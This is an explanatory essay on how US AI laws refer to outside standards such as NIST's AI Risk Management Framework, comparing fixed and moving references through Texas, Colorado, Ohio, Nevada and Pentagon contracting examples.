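# AI laws that refer to outside standards and lists that change

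## What it means for a law to refer to an outside standard

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) leave part of their content out. They rely instead on a text, a list or a number that somebody other than the lawmaker writes and keeps up to date. Texas enacted a plain example in 2025. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a company that has broken the state's AI statute escapes liability if it found the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of a guide to the risks of generative AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with no part in Texas government, publishes that guide. On the day NIST issues a new version, the thing a Texas defendant has to prove changes, although no Texas legislator has voted and every word of the statute is where it was. (A defendant may rely on another recognised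 risk framework instead, so the NIST guide is not the only way in. It is the only one the legislature named.)

### The basic terms

An outside standard is any text, list or number that a law relies on and that someone other than the lawmaker writes or updates. The sentence in the law that refers to it is the reference clause. In incorporation by reference, a lawmaker gives an outside text legal force by naming it instead of reprinting it. Much of the appeal is brevity. One Texas clause, for example, is 47 words long and refers to a guide that runs to dozens of pages.

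With a fixed reference (lawyers call it "static"), the law adopts one dated version, such as the July 2024 version of the NIST guide, and later versions have no effect. With a moving reference ("dynamic" or "ambulatory"), the law adopts the outside standard as its publisher revises it. The words "most recent version" make the Texas reference a moving one. Some clauses have neither a date nor a phrase like "as amended", and a court may then have to work out what the legislature meant.

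The choice between a fixed and a moving reference matters because a moving reference can delegate lawmaking, meaning that the legislature hands someone else the power to make or complete a rule. Legislators can read the whole of a fixed reference before they vote, but a moving reference also covers later versions that have not been written yet. American judges apply the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that limits how much lawmaking power a legislature may hand over. They tend to be warier of private delegation, where the power goes to a body outside government, such as a trade or standards organisation. Lawmakers also face the risk of drift, in which a change in the outside standard, or in the world it measures, moves the law away from what they enacted. Drift can happen even with a fixed reference, because technology can change while the wording stays the same.

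Laws referred to outside standards before AI. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises its National Electrical Code every three years, and states and cities give the code the force of law by adopting a named edition, often with local changes. Neighbouring towns can therefore enforce different editions, and a town that is slow to vote may require its electricians to follow a text two or three editions old. Many places adopt model building codes in the same way. The electrical code dates from 1897 and NIST's first AI framework from 2023, so a lawmaker who refers to the AI framework knows far less about how it will change over time.

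### Three things that resemble a reference

A legislature can also copy an outside text into its own statute, as Texas did in the same act. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence system" follows the wording that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted when it revised its own definition in 2023. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, prints both the OECD text and the sentence in Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which is identical to the Texas one. If the OECD revises its definition again, the Texas definition will stay the same until the legislature amends it, whereas an outsider can alter the act's defence.

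A legislature can also give an agency power to make rules. The agency then knows that it is making law, works within limits set by the legislature, and usually has to publish a draft and take comments on it. NIST also takes comments, but on whether its guide is good advice, and a commenter in Oregon has no particular reason to think about penalties in Texas. Some proposals combine the two techniques. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of state AI laws, describes a New York bill that would require companies to follow NIST's framework or another outside standard that the state's attorney general designates.

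Adams and colleagues argue that lawmakers now have to settle definitions themselves, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Their claim seems to me too strong as a general rule.

Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a vague word, but Congress may still expressly authorize an agency to define a term.

Courts also use industry practice as evidence where no statute refers to it. In a negligence case, what careful firms in the same trade do helps to show whether the defendant took reasonable care. Fryc cites a South Carolina appeals court that in 2000 called such evidence "often highly probative", and a federal court in Florida that in 2012 admitted advisory guidelines as relevant though not conclusive. An AI company that ignored NIST's advice could therefore have that advice used as evidence against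 it, even in a state with no AI law. But the judge or jury decides afterwards how much weight to give the evidence, whereas with a reference clause the legislature decides in advance how much following the standard counts. When the standard is only evidence, a company that followed it can still lose. Fryc lists cases in which such companies remained exposed to punitive damages, one of them because the manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money.

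### The four kinds of outside standard in AI laws

Government frameworks are general advice from a public body, like the NIST guide in the Texas act.

A designation list is an official list of countries, companies or products, and being on it has legal consequences. The US Commerce Department, for example, keeps a list of foreign adversaries that includes China and Russia. A legislature that wants to keep the listed countries' AI products off government computers can refer to the list in its statute instead of naming the countries.

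Private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards, including ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Colorado's 2024 act, as passed, required companies that deploy high-risk AI to run a risk programme in line with ISO 42001, the NIST framework or another recognised framework. The European Union has a more formal system, in which European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take it to meet the law unless someone shows otherwise.

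Numerical thresholds are the oddest of the four, since a number has no author in the ordinary sense. The most common one in AI law is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies to a model. Lawmakers mostly use it to define frontier models, the legal category for the most advanced general-purpose models. President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order that President Trump later revoked, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order told the Commerce Secretary to define and update the technical conditions that would replace that threshold. The number counts as an outside standard because the Secretary could reset it, whereas a threshold that only the legislature can change is ordinary statutory text.

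### NIST and its voluntary framework

NIST is the federal government's measurement institute. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials, keeps official time and publishes technical guidance. It does not license or fine AI companies. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a framework for managing AI risk. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, after a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts.

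The framework has four core functions. An organisation sets up policies and responsibilities ("govern"), works out a system's context and risks ("map"), tests and tracks those risks ("measure"), and acts on them ("manage"). *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST's main page on the subject, dates the Generative AI Profile, the companion guide that Texas names, to 26 July 2024. Organisations can choose among the profile's suggested actions according to their own goals and priorities.

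Both documents were written for voluntary use. NIST wants organisations of every size and sector to be able to use the framework "in varying degrees and capacities", and it calls the text a living document, which it is now revising. The framework doesn't specify how much of it an organisation must follow. That suits voluntary guidance, but a Texas court applying the statutory phrase "substantially complies" would have to decide how much is enough.

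A voluntary text gets legal force only from the law that names it, and the amount of force varies. Colorado's original act required deployers to have a risk programme in line with a recognised framework (a state working group has since proposed dropping the references). California requires frontier developers to disclose whether and how far they build national and international standards into their work. Texas does not require anyone to use the Profile, but offers something close to an affirmative defence, which is a fact that defeats liability if the defendant proves it. AI laws often call this a safe harbour. Fryc concludes that the NIST and ISO texts are turning into "de facto legal requirements". That was fair for Colorado's original act but overstates the position in Texas, where a company that ignores the Profile breaks no law and only gives up one way of defending itself.

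### Borrowed definitions

The most common reference in American AI law is in the definitions section, where the drafter adopts another statute's definition of AI. Adams and colleagues trace nearly all legal definitions of AI to four families, and find that the definition drafters most often adopt by reference, unchanged, is the one in the defence authorisation act of 2018. That definition has five alternative branches, one of which covers techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Congress wrote it so that the Defense Department could coordinate its programmes and count its spending, and its breadth did little harm for that purpose. In a law that imposes duties, the same branch might cover simple statistical models and rule-based software.

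The 2020 act that also led to the AI RMF contains a second definition, now at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Presidents Biden and Trump used it in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. The January 2025 order, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces in its notes, defines AI in one sentence that only cites the section. A 2022 statute and a 2025 White House budget office memorandum on agencies' use of AI still refer to the 2018 definition, so both definitions are in force.

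When Congress borrows from one of its own earlier acts, it delegates no power, but it can still change a law by accident, because an amendment to the earlier act may carry through to every law that borrows from it. The same can happen within a state's code. The Texas biometric and data-privacy statutes now take their definition of "artificial intelligence system" from section 551.001 of the new act. If the legislature later amends that section to settle a question about chatbots, it could also change the rules on fingerprints.

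On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to tell its grant applicants what the new term meant. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the text of 9401(3), altered by one bracketed word, so the borrowed meaning stayed the same under the new name. Document titles are less consistent. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the institute updated the day after the order, has the new term in its heading but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. The Texas clause identifies the Profile by its full title, so a retitled edition would leave room for dispute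 over whether the clause covers it.

### How federal regulations take in outside texts

For decades, federal agencies have followed a set procedure that permits only fixed references. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), an agency must publish its regulations in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and it generally cannot enforce a rule that it should have published there but did not. Reprinting a 900-page engineering code would meet this requirement but would be impractically long, so Congress provided that outside material counts as published if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves the incorporation. Lexaris' *1 CFR Part 51* reproduces this provision.

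The Director's conditions are in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the Code, an agency must write to the Director at least 20 working days before it submits the final rule for publication. It must also summarise the material in the rule's preamble and explain there how people can obtain it, use the prescribed wording, and have a copy on file at the Office of the Federal Register. The Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) records that petitioners pressed the Office to accept only standards that anyone can read online for free, but the broader phrase "reasonably available" remained.

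Approval covers only one edition of a publication. Section 51.1(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), which has not changed since, excludes later amendments and revisions. If a federal agency wanted to write the Texas defence into a regulation of its own, it would have to name the July 2024 Profile. A new edition from NIST would have no effect on the rule until the agency amended its regulation and obtained a new approval. Anyone who wanted to know what the rule required in a given year could go to the Office and read that exact text. The disadvantage is that the named edition can become outdated, and in the Code's earlier decades some agencies enforced newer editions than the ones their regulations named.

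Part 51 governs federal agencies when they write regulations. It does not bind Congress or state legislatures when they write statutes, so Texas was free to write "most recent version".

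## Choosing between writing the rule out, a fixed version, the latest version and an agency

Texas could have written its defence in four ways. The legislature could have listed in the statute the precautions a company has to take. It could have named the July 2024 edition of the Generative AI Profile or, as it did, the most recent edition. Or it could have told the state's attorney general to adopt a risk standard by rule and keep it up to date.

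All four options could produce the same text on the day the law takes effect. They differ later, when NIST publishes something new and the legislature doesn't act. A rule written out in the statute and a fixed reference both stay the same, while a moving reference changes automatically. If an agency sets the rule, the result depends on whether it has the staff and the will to act. So the drafter is largely choosing what happens when nobody acts, and legislatures leave most of their old laws alone most of the time. The Texas legislature meets in regular session for 140 days every second year. If NIST revised the Profile in June 2027, legislators who disliked the new edition would have to wait until January 2029 to respond, unless the governor called a special session.

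| | Write the rule out | Name a dated version | Name the latest version | Direct an agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The rule ages | The rule ages | The rule changes | The rule ages, or never appears |
| Speed of an update | Next session, at best | Next session, at best | The day the publisher acts | Months to years |
| Expertise | Legislative staff and witnesses | The publisher's, as of that date | The publisher's, up to date | The agency's own |
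| Cost | Highest for the legislature | Low at first, then a vote for each edition | Lowest for the legislature; companies must watch the publisher | Agency staff and budget |
| Uniformity across states | Poor, unless states copy each other | Good until states update at different times | Good among states that name the same text | Depends on each agency |
| Notice to those bound | The statute book | One document that anyone can identify | Readers must work out which edition is current | A published rule, usually after public comment |
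| Who answers for it | Legislators | Legislators | Legislators for the reference, the publisher for the content | The agency, to the courts and the legislature |

### Legislature or agency

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares statutes and agency rules as ways to define the term "frontier model". Most of its reasoning also applies to other technical rules. More people can block a statute than an agency rule, so agencies can make more rules, in finer detail, and amend them sooner. Agency staff can also spend years on one subject, while a legislator's office has to cover every subject. But a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn. For example, a company can challenge a regulation by arguing that the agency exceeded its powers, but it can't challenge a statute that way.

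Lawmakers can also fix some numbers in the statute and let an agency change others. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a $100 million cost floor that only another statute could change, and would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. If the agency had adopted no regulation by then, the original computing threshold would have stayed in force.

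That fallback deals with a common weakness of the agency option, which is delay. President Biden's 2023 order similarly told the Commerce Department to replace a placeholder threshold with proper technical conditions. The department published a proposal in September 2024 but had not made it final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Agencies can move faster than legislatures but often don't, so a law that depends on an agency rule needs some provisions of its own until the rule is final.

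### The case for letting the reference move

The law professor Michael Dorf gives the fullest defence of moving references, along with a warning, in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008). He starts from the fact that lawmakers widely adopt one another's law, future changes included. "Foreign" law here means the law of any other polity, so a state that adopts federal law counts. Lawmakers do this because it saves them the work of legislating and can give them better rules than they would write alone. It also solves collective action problems, in which everyone gains if all act together but nobody gains much by acting first.

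State income tax shows how much work borrowing can save. Most states, as Thimmesch (2022) describes, start from the federal figure for adjusted gross income, so their legislatures don't have to decide whether gifts count as income or how much of a business lunch a taxpayer may deduct. According to TaxProf Blog, twenty-one states adopt Congress's changes automatically and seventeen adopt the federal code as it stood on a set date. States do this even though few people admire the code, which a bipartisan study quoted in *State Individual Income Tax Conformity in Practice* (2019) called "fundamentally unfair, far too complex". Convenience therefore explains the borrowing better than the quality of the code does. A taxpayer works out most of the numbers once, and a state can rely on federal audits and case law.

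The same argument applies to AI companies that sell in every state. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites collections of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards on or near the subject, and describes companies that cannot tell which of them to follow. One remedy it discusses is for several governments to build the same standards into their rules. Fixed references achieve this only for a while. If Ohio names the 2024 edition of a standard and Texas names the 2027 edition, a company again faces two rules. States that all name the latest edition keep the same rule without having to negotiate. The paper also warns that when a government repeats existing rules, it makes the landscape simpler but entrenches those rules, whereas a government that writes its own might improve on them.

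Federal policy supports part of this case. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1996 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where industry, users and others agree on a text, instead of writing their own. An agency may decline if the standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it must then explain why to OMB, the White House budget office. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets out how agencies should carry out the policy. Both texts rest on the view that specialists outside government usually write better technical rules, and that agencies waste money by duplicating them.

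The federal directives that tell agencies to use outside standards, including the 1996 act, are weaker support for a reference to the latest version than they may seem. Federal Register procedures require agencies to adopt one edition at a time, and the directives don't bind state legislatures. The 1996 act is also mainly about standards from private bodies, whereas the NIST AI RMF, which American AI laws cite most readily, is a government publication. A drafter can fairly cite the act to support using outside expertise, but it offers little support for accepting future versions in advance.

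### The case against, and the replies

The Lacey Act contains one of the most extreme moving references in American law. The act makes it a federal crime to import plants or animals taken in violation of another country's law. Paul Larkin of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, objects in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2015) that this lets every foreign government define part of a federal offence, although no American voted for any of them. He cites a group of seafood importers whose convictions a federal appeals court upheld in 2003. The convictions rested on Honduran fishing regulations that the Honduran government by then maintained were invalid.

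Larkin also argues that a criminal law must be readily available, in English, understandable to an ordinary person, and fixed. Much of this applies only weakly to the AI clauses. NIST is a US government agency that publishes its guides free and in English, and the Texas clause creates no crime, only a defence to a civil penalty. A company that never hears of a new edition may lose that defence, which is a lesser wrong than imprisoning someone under a foreign regulation they never read. The requirement that law be fixed does apply, at least in part. A company designs its review process months before anyone sues it, and under a clause that specifies only the "most recent version", it cannot know which edition a court will apply to work it did under the old one.

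Defenders of moving references usually answer the democratic objection by saying that the legislature can repeal the clause whenever it likes. Dorf accepts that this matters, but argues that any moving reference delegates some lawmaking power, and that the loss to self-government grows as the reference becomes harder to revoke, until it comes close to giving up sovereignty. A treaty organisation is the hardest case, because members get the benefit of cooperation only if nobody can easily leave. Dorf thinks seats on the body that writes the rules make up for some of the loss, but not all of it.

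Texas is a long way from that extreme. Its legislature can delete the reference to NIST with an ordinary bill. But the practical barriers can rise while the formal ones stay put. If thirty states relied on the Profile and companies had built their compliance departments around it, Texas would pay a real price for going its own way, and it would have no seat at NIST, beyond the chance that anyone has to comment on a draft. The uniformity that makes a moving reference attractive is also what makes it hard to leave. (Some state constitutions forbid such references outright. Many state courts, as Rossi, in *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law*, reports, have used the nondelegation doctrine to stop legislatures from adopting future federal law.)

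Repeal also depends on somebody noticing the change. Scholars of state tax have worked on this problem for longer than anyone in AI policy. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the tax scholar Ruth Mason suggested that states might prefer fixed references, so that a vote in Congress doesn't suddenly change their revenue. She also suggested that Congress might publish a yearly list of its changes so that states could decide which ones to refuse. The second remedy would take little work and would suit NIST, which already compares editions of some of its documents line by line.

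Opponents of moving references prefer a fixed version, which guarantees that the legislature had one chance to review the text. But few legislators read technical annexes, and hardly any return to check whether the version they cited still makes sense. Whether that one chance is worth more than an up-to-date text depends on how much new editions tend to change. One well-documented episode bears on this.

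### How the Pentagon stopped a moving reference

Companies that work for the US Defense Department often hold sensitive but unclassified information on their own computers. A standard contract clause, 252.204-7012, requires them to protect it by following NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements. The clause originally gave no revision number. It bound a contractor to the version in effect when the department issued the solicitation (the invitation to bid), unless the contracting officer authorised something else. By default, a new revision therefore applied only to contracts whose solicitations were issued after it took effect.

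This worked while NIST made only small changes. Revision 2, of February 2020, was mostly editorial changes to the 110 requirements that contractors already had to meet, but Revision 3 was a rewrite. In July 2023 the Pentagon office that runs contractor certification complained to NIST that many requirements in the draft assumed small, walled-off computer systems, whereas many contractors wanted to apply them across a whole company network. The office asked for changes to make the requirements feasible (DoD Chief Information Officer, 2023).

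On 2 May 2024, with Revision 3 almost ready, the Pentagon issued a class deviation requiring contracting officers to use a clause that named Revision 2. A class deviation lets an agency replace part of the procurement regulations for a whole class of contracts, without rulemaking, until the agency rescinds the change or writes it into the regulations (Summit 7, *The End of SPRS Scores Sort Of*). This one took effect immediately, according to the law firm Wiley (*Not So Fast, NIST*, 2024). NIST published the final Revision 3 on 14 May, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

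Without the deviation, a contract that grew out of a solicitation of 13 May would have required Revision 2, and one from 15 May would have required Revision 3. Most contractors run one network for all their customers, so a company with both contracts would have had to satisfy both texts on the same machines. Suppliers would have fared worse. The clause obliges each contractor to pass it down to its subcontractors, so a small machine shop would have inherited whichever revision each of its customers happened to carry. At the same time the Pentagon was setting up a certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and its proposed rule named Revision 2. Summit 7's *Crisis Averted* describes the result as two baselines at once, one for the contract and one for the certificate. (Its claim that Revision 3 would have bound contractors immediately is too broad, since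 contracts already signed would have kept the older text.)

NIST also deliberately left blanks in many of the new text's requirements, such as how often to review an account, for the government customer to fill in. The number of requirements fell from 110 to 97, Holland & Knight (2025) reported, but the revision changed the requirements more than it eased them. The Pentagon had published no values for the blanks in May 2024 and released them only in spring 2025. Crowell & Moring's *DoD Specifies Implementation Requirements for NIST 800-171 Cyber Standard* (2025) said the release hinted that a move to Revision 3 might be near. If the old clause had stayed in force, contractors would have spent about a year filling in the blanks themselves. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* (2024), a notice to the company's suppliers, called the move to Revision 3 "a significant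 undertaking for the industry".

The department still hasn't moved to Revision 3. In July 2026 the department, which now uses the name Department of War, suspended the next phase of certification and set up a task force to review the programme. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) keeps Revision 2 as the baseline for contractors in the meantime. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported in September that industry had sent more than 1,100 responses. By the end of October, nearly two and a half years after Revision 3 appeared, a move toward it was among the task force's options, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, but the department had approved none of them.

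The repair also left inconsistencies. The 2026 clause names Revision 2 but keeps the old words about the version "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", which now either do nothing or contradict the revision number. A companion provision, 252.204-7008, names no revision. A company that bids today therefore promises to implement the requirements now in effect, which read literally means Revision 3, and then signs a contract that requires Revision 2. Nobody seems to enforce the literal reading, but a drafter who ties a changing reference to one version should check every other place that repeats it.

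Opponents of moving references can argue that this episode shows a text may be suitable for publication but not as a legal requirement, and that the body that writes it may not recognize this. NIST had the Pentagon's comments for ten months and still published something the Pentagon would not use. Supporters can answer that the clause tracked NIST for years without trouble, and that one official memo dealt with the problem when it came. They can add that the frozen version is still in force even though the reason for freezing it no longer applies.

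The supporters' answer depends on the memo. The Pentagon could quickly suspend the clause's wording because it had written the clause and ran the contracts. No Texas official can suspend the wording of a statute. If NIST rewrote the Generative AI Profile as thoroughly as it rewrote SP 800-171, the new edition would govern the Texas defence until the legislature next met.

### Ohio, Nevada and the web accessibility rule

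A law can refer to the latest version of a standard and still delay the effect of revisions, as Ohio's does. Under chapter 1354 of the state's code, in force since 2018, a company sued over a data breach has an affirmative defence to certain claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to the current version of one of several named frameworks, including NIST's cybersecurity framework and SP 800-171. When the publisher issues a final revision, the company has one year from the publication date printed on it to conform. Anyone can look up that date, and the delay gives companies time to rebuild their systems and the legislature time to object.

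Ohio's one-year deadline is still a guess about how long the work takes, and it is the same for every framework on the list. Companies that relied on SP 800-171 had until 14 May 2025 to conform to Revision 3, but the Pentagon was holding its contractors to Revision 2 on that date and still is. An Ohio defence contractor that wanted to use that framework for the state's legal defence therefore had to follow Revision 3 for lawsuits and Revision 2 for its contracts. It could switch to another framework on the list, which is a good reason to have a list. Both governments had used references that followed updates to the document, which was sensible for each alone, but their requirements diverged when the Pentagon stopped following the updates and Ohio continued.

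Nevada leaves the timing to the publisher. Since 2010 its law has required businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard by the date set in the standard or by its publisher. The publisher is the PCI Security Standards Council, a private body founded by the big card companies, and delegating to a private body raises constitutional questions of its own. The Council knows the standard well and can fit the transition to the changes. When it published version 4.0 in March 2022, it let merchants use the old version for two more years and gave them until March 2025 to meet many of the new requirements. That is more generous than the year Ohio allows and probably more realistic. But Nevada has given the Council control of the timetable as well as the content, and the Council could shorten future transitions. Few people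 object, perhaps because merchants had already promised their banks by contract to follow the standard.

The US Justice Department chose a fixed version for its April 2024 rule on the websites and apps of state and local governments. The rule requires these governments to meet version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, at the middle of three levels of strictness. The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, published that version in June 2018. Version 2.2 came out in October 2023, so the rule was already one version behind when the department issued it. The department had proposed the rule two months before version 2.2 came out, and it kept the version the public had been able to comment on.

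The lag does little harm here because each new version of the Consortium's guidelines keeps nearly everything in the one before. At the level the rule uses, version 2.1 has 50 criteria, and version 2.2 drops one of them and adds six. A city that builds its site to the newer version therefore meets almost all of the older one's requirements, and the rule also accepts alternatives that give people equal or better access. The fixed reference sets a minimum that a city can exceed without breaking the rule. A fixed reference to SP 800-171 could not work this way, because Revision 3 merged, dropped and rewrote requirements, and a company that moved ahead of its contract risked failing an assessment against Revision 2. Before choosing, a drafter can look at the last few editions and check whether a company that met the new one would also have met the old.

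### How far fixed references fall behind

The web accessibility rule named a text nearly six years old. In January 2017, the federal government's rule for its own websites, under section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, adopted version 2.0 of the same guidelines, which dated from December 2008 and was already eight years old. The Consortium published version 2.1 seventeen months later. In 2022, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was proposing to update a forklift regulation that relied on a 53-year-old industry standard from 1969.

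These are not a random sample, because people tend to write about references that are strikingly old. Age alone also doesn't prove harm. OSHA's policy is to overlook a breach of an old standard when the employer follows a newer one that protects workers at least as well. This keeps people safe, but the written law then differs from the law as enforced, and employers can't tell which applies unless they know the policy.

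The numbers do show that a promise to update a fixed reference later is unreliable unless something forces the update. Delays do more harm in AI law. An eight-year-old text about AI would today date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In an optional defence like the Texas one, a stale reference would gradually become useless to defendants. In a law that imposed duties, it would make companies spend money on precautions against the wrong risks.

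### "Or any successor document"

A moving reference also has to identify what it follows. The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced in 2023 and Congress did not pass, would have made federal agencies use NIST's framework. The bill identified the framework by title and number, NIST AI 100-1, and added "or any successor document".

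The words "or any successor document" solve a problem that the Texas and Ohio clauses leave open. Ohio's statute names the "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity", which was NIST's title in 2018. In February 2024 NIST published a new version as "The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0". A plaintiff's lawyer can now argue that Ohio's defence has lapsed. A sensible judge would reject that argument, but the successor wording would have prevented it. Nevada's clause covers the publisher in the same way, by referring to the Council "or its successor organization", so that the law would still apply after a merger or a change of name.

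The word "successor" is also unclear. If NIST split the framework into one guide for chatbots and another for autonomous agents, either, both or neither could be the successor. If it withdrew the framework without replacing it, the old text might remain in force or the duty might disappear. A revised edition under the same number might count as a later version of the same document rather than a successor, so a careful clause would cover later versions as well as successors. The wording also leaves open who decides. NIST can state on the cover of a new guide that it replaces an old one, and courts would probably accept that. The publisher would then choose both what the standard requires and which of its documents the law has adopted.

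## Choosing what compliance with the outside standard does in law

After choosing a text and a version, a drafter has to decide what legal effect following it will have. Two states can name the same edition of the same NIST guide, but one may order companies to follow it while the other only lets a jury hear about it. American AI laws and bills give outside standards five kinds of legal effect, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

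| Effect | What following the standard does | Who has to prove what | What a new edition changes, if the reference moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Avoids a violation | The state proves that the company fell short | What every covered company must do |
| Presumption | The company counts as having met the law, unless the state shows otherwise | The company proves that it followed the standard; the state may then prove a violation anyway | What earns the presumption; a company that lags can still win on other evidence |
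| Affirmative defence | Excuses a violation | The company proves every element | What the defence requires; companies that never need it notice nothing |
| Duty to disclose | Nothing directly; the company must publish how it uses standards | The state proves that the company published nothing, misled the public or broke its own promise | Nothing, until the company revises its own document |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Helps to persuade a judge or jury | The injured person proves carelessness | What experts can say about later conduct |

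The order reflects how much the standard affects a company's ordinary work. A duty applies every day to every company the law covers, whereas a defence matters only to a company already accused of breaking the law. Ranking the effects by their strength in court would give a different order, since a company that proves a complete defence wins, while the state can still overcome a presumption. A legislature can also combine effects, as Colorado did with three in one act.

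### Colorado's duty, presumption and defence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially contribute to important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs or housing. It required companies using such systems, which it called deployers, to have a risk programme that was "reasonable considering" the NIST AI RMF, ISO 42001 or another recognised framework, as well as the company's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. The programme therefore did not have to match a framework as closely as Fryc's summary suggests. A small lender could have skipped a NIST recommendation that made no sense for it and argued that its programme was still reasonable, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. A new edition from NIST would have changed what the attorney general could measure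 a programme against, without making every new recommendation mandatory.

Montana's duty is narrower. SB 212, as Fryc summarises it, requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers outside standards. A company that reads a new edition of a standard and writes down why it rejects most of the advice has arguably considered that edition. The duty is therefore easy to keep current but hard to enforce, because the state has to show that the company gave the standard no real thought.

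Colorado also required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by their systems. In a suit by the attorney general, a deployer was presumed to have taken reasonable care if it had complied with its duties under that section, including the risk programme, and with any rules the attorney general had made. The attorney general could still win by proving that the deployer had been careless despite the programme. A deployer that had fallen behind a new edition of the standard might have lost the presumption, but it could have brought other evidence of care. Washington's HB 2157, a bill that Fryc describes, directly presumes that a company conforms to the statute if it follows the NIST AI RMF or ISO 42001. European law has a similar presumption of conformity, but the standards behind it are written to fit a particular EU law, whereas NIST did not write its framework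 to fit the Washington bill.

To use Colorado's affirmative defence, a company had to meet two requirements. It had to discover and cure the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Apart from that violation, it also had to comply with the latest AI RMF "and" ISO 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The risk programme clause joined NIST and ISO with "or", so a company could have met its duty by following the NIST framework alone and later found that the defence also required an ISO standard it had never bought. The drafters may have wanted the defence to be harder to use, or the difference may equally have been a slip.

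The act expressly put the burden of proving the defence on the company. It also tied the meaning of red teaming to how NIST defines or uses the term, without specifying a date. If NIST changed its glossary, the defence could change even if the framework stayed the same. A drafter checking a bill for moving references can easily miss one in a definition like this.

### Why Colorado dropped its references

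No company ever had to comply with the act, because the legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026 and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not refer to NIST or ISO. It requires companies to tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them, to explain a bad outcome within thirty days, and to offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

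Opponents of the Colorado act objected mainly to the duties it imposed. When Polis signed it, he complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Industry lobbied against the act, and Elon Musk's company x.AI sued to block it. The federal government joined that suit, and a December 2025 executive order had already named the statute, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) notes. The legal blog network LexBlog attributes the changes mostly to business pressure and a working group that Polis set up, and thinks the federal pressure mainly affected how quickly they came. The replacement dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk programme, along with the references to outside standards in those provisions.

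People disagree about how much Colorado lost. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, argues that losing the affirmative defences matters less than it seems because the new obligations are more clear-cut. The firm has a point about the defences, though not about safety. A company that must "use reasonable care" wants a document explaining what that means, but it needs no such help with a duty to send a notice within thirty days. So a drafter considering a reference clause might first check whether the duty itself is too vague.

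The new act still relies on outside texts, but they are federal statutes and regulations. A lender that sends a customer the notice required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act need not send a separate Colorado notice. This exception applies only if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements, so it mainly reduces the number of notices rather than the work of preparing them. Schools can use the channels that federal student-records law already requires them to maintain.

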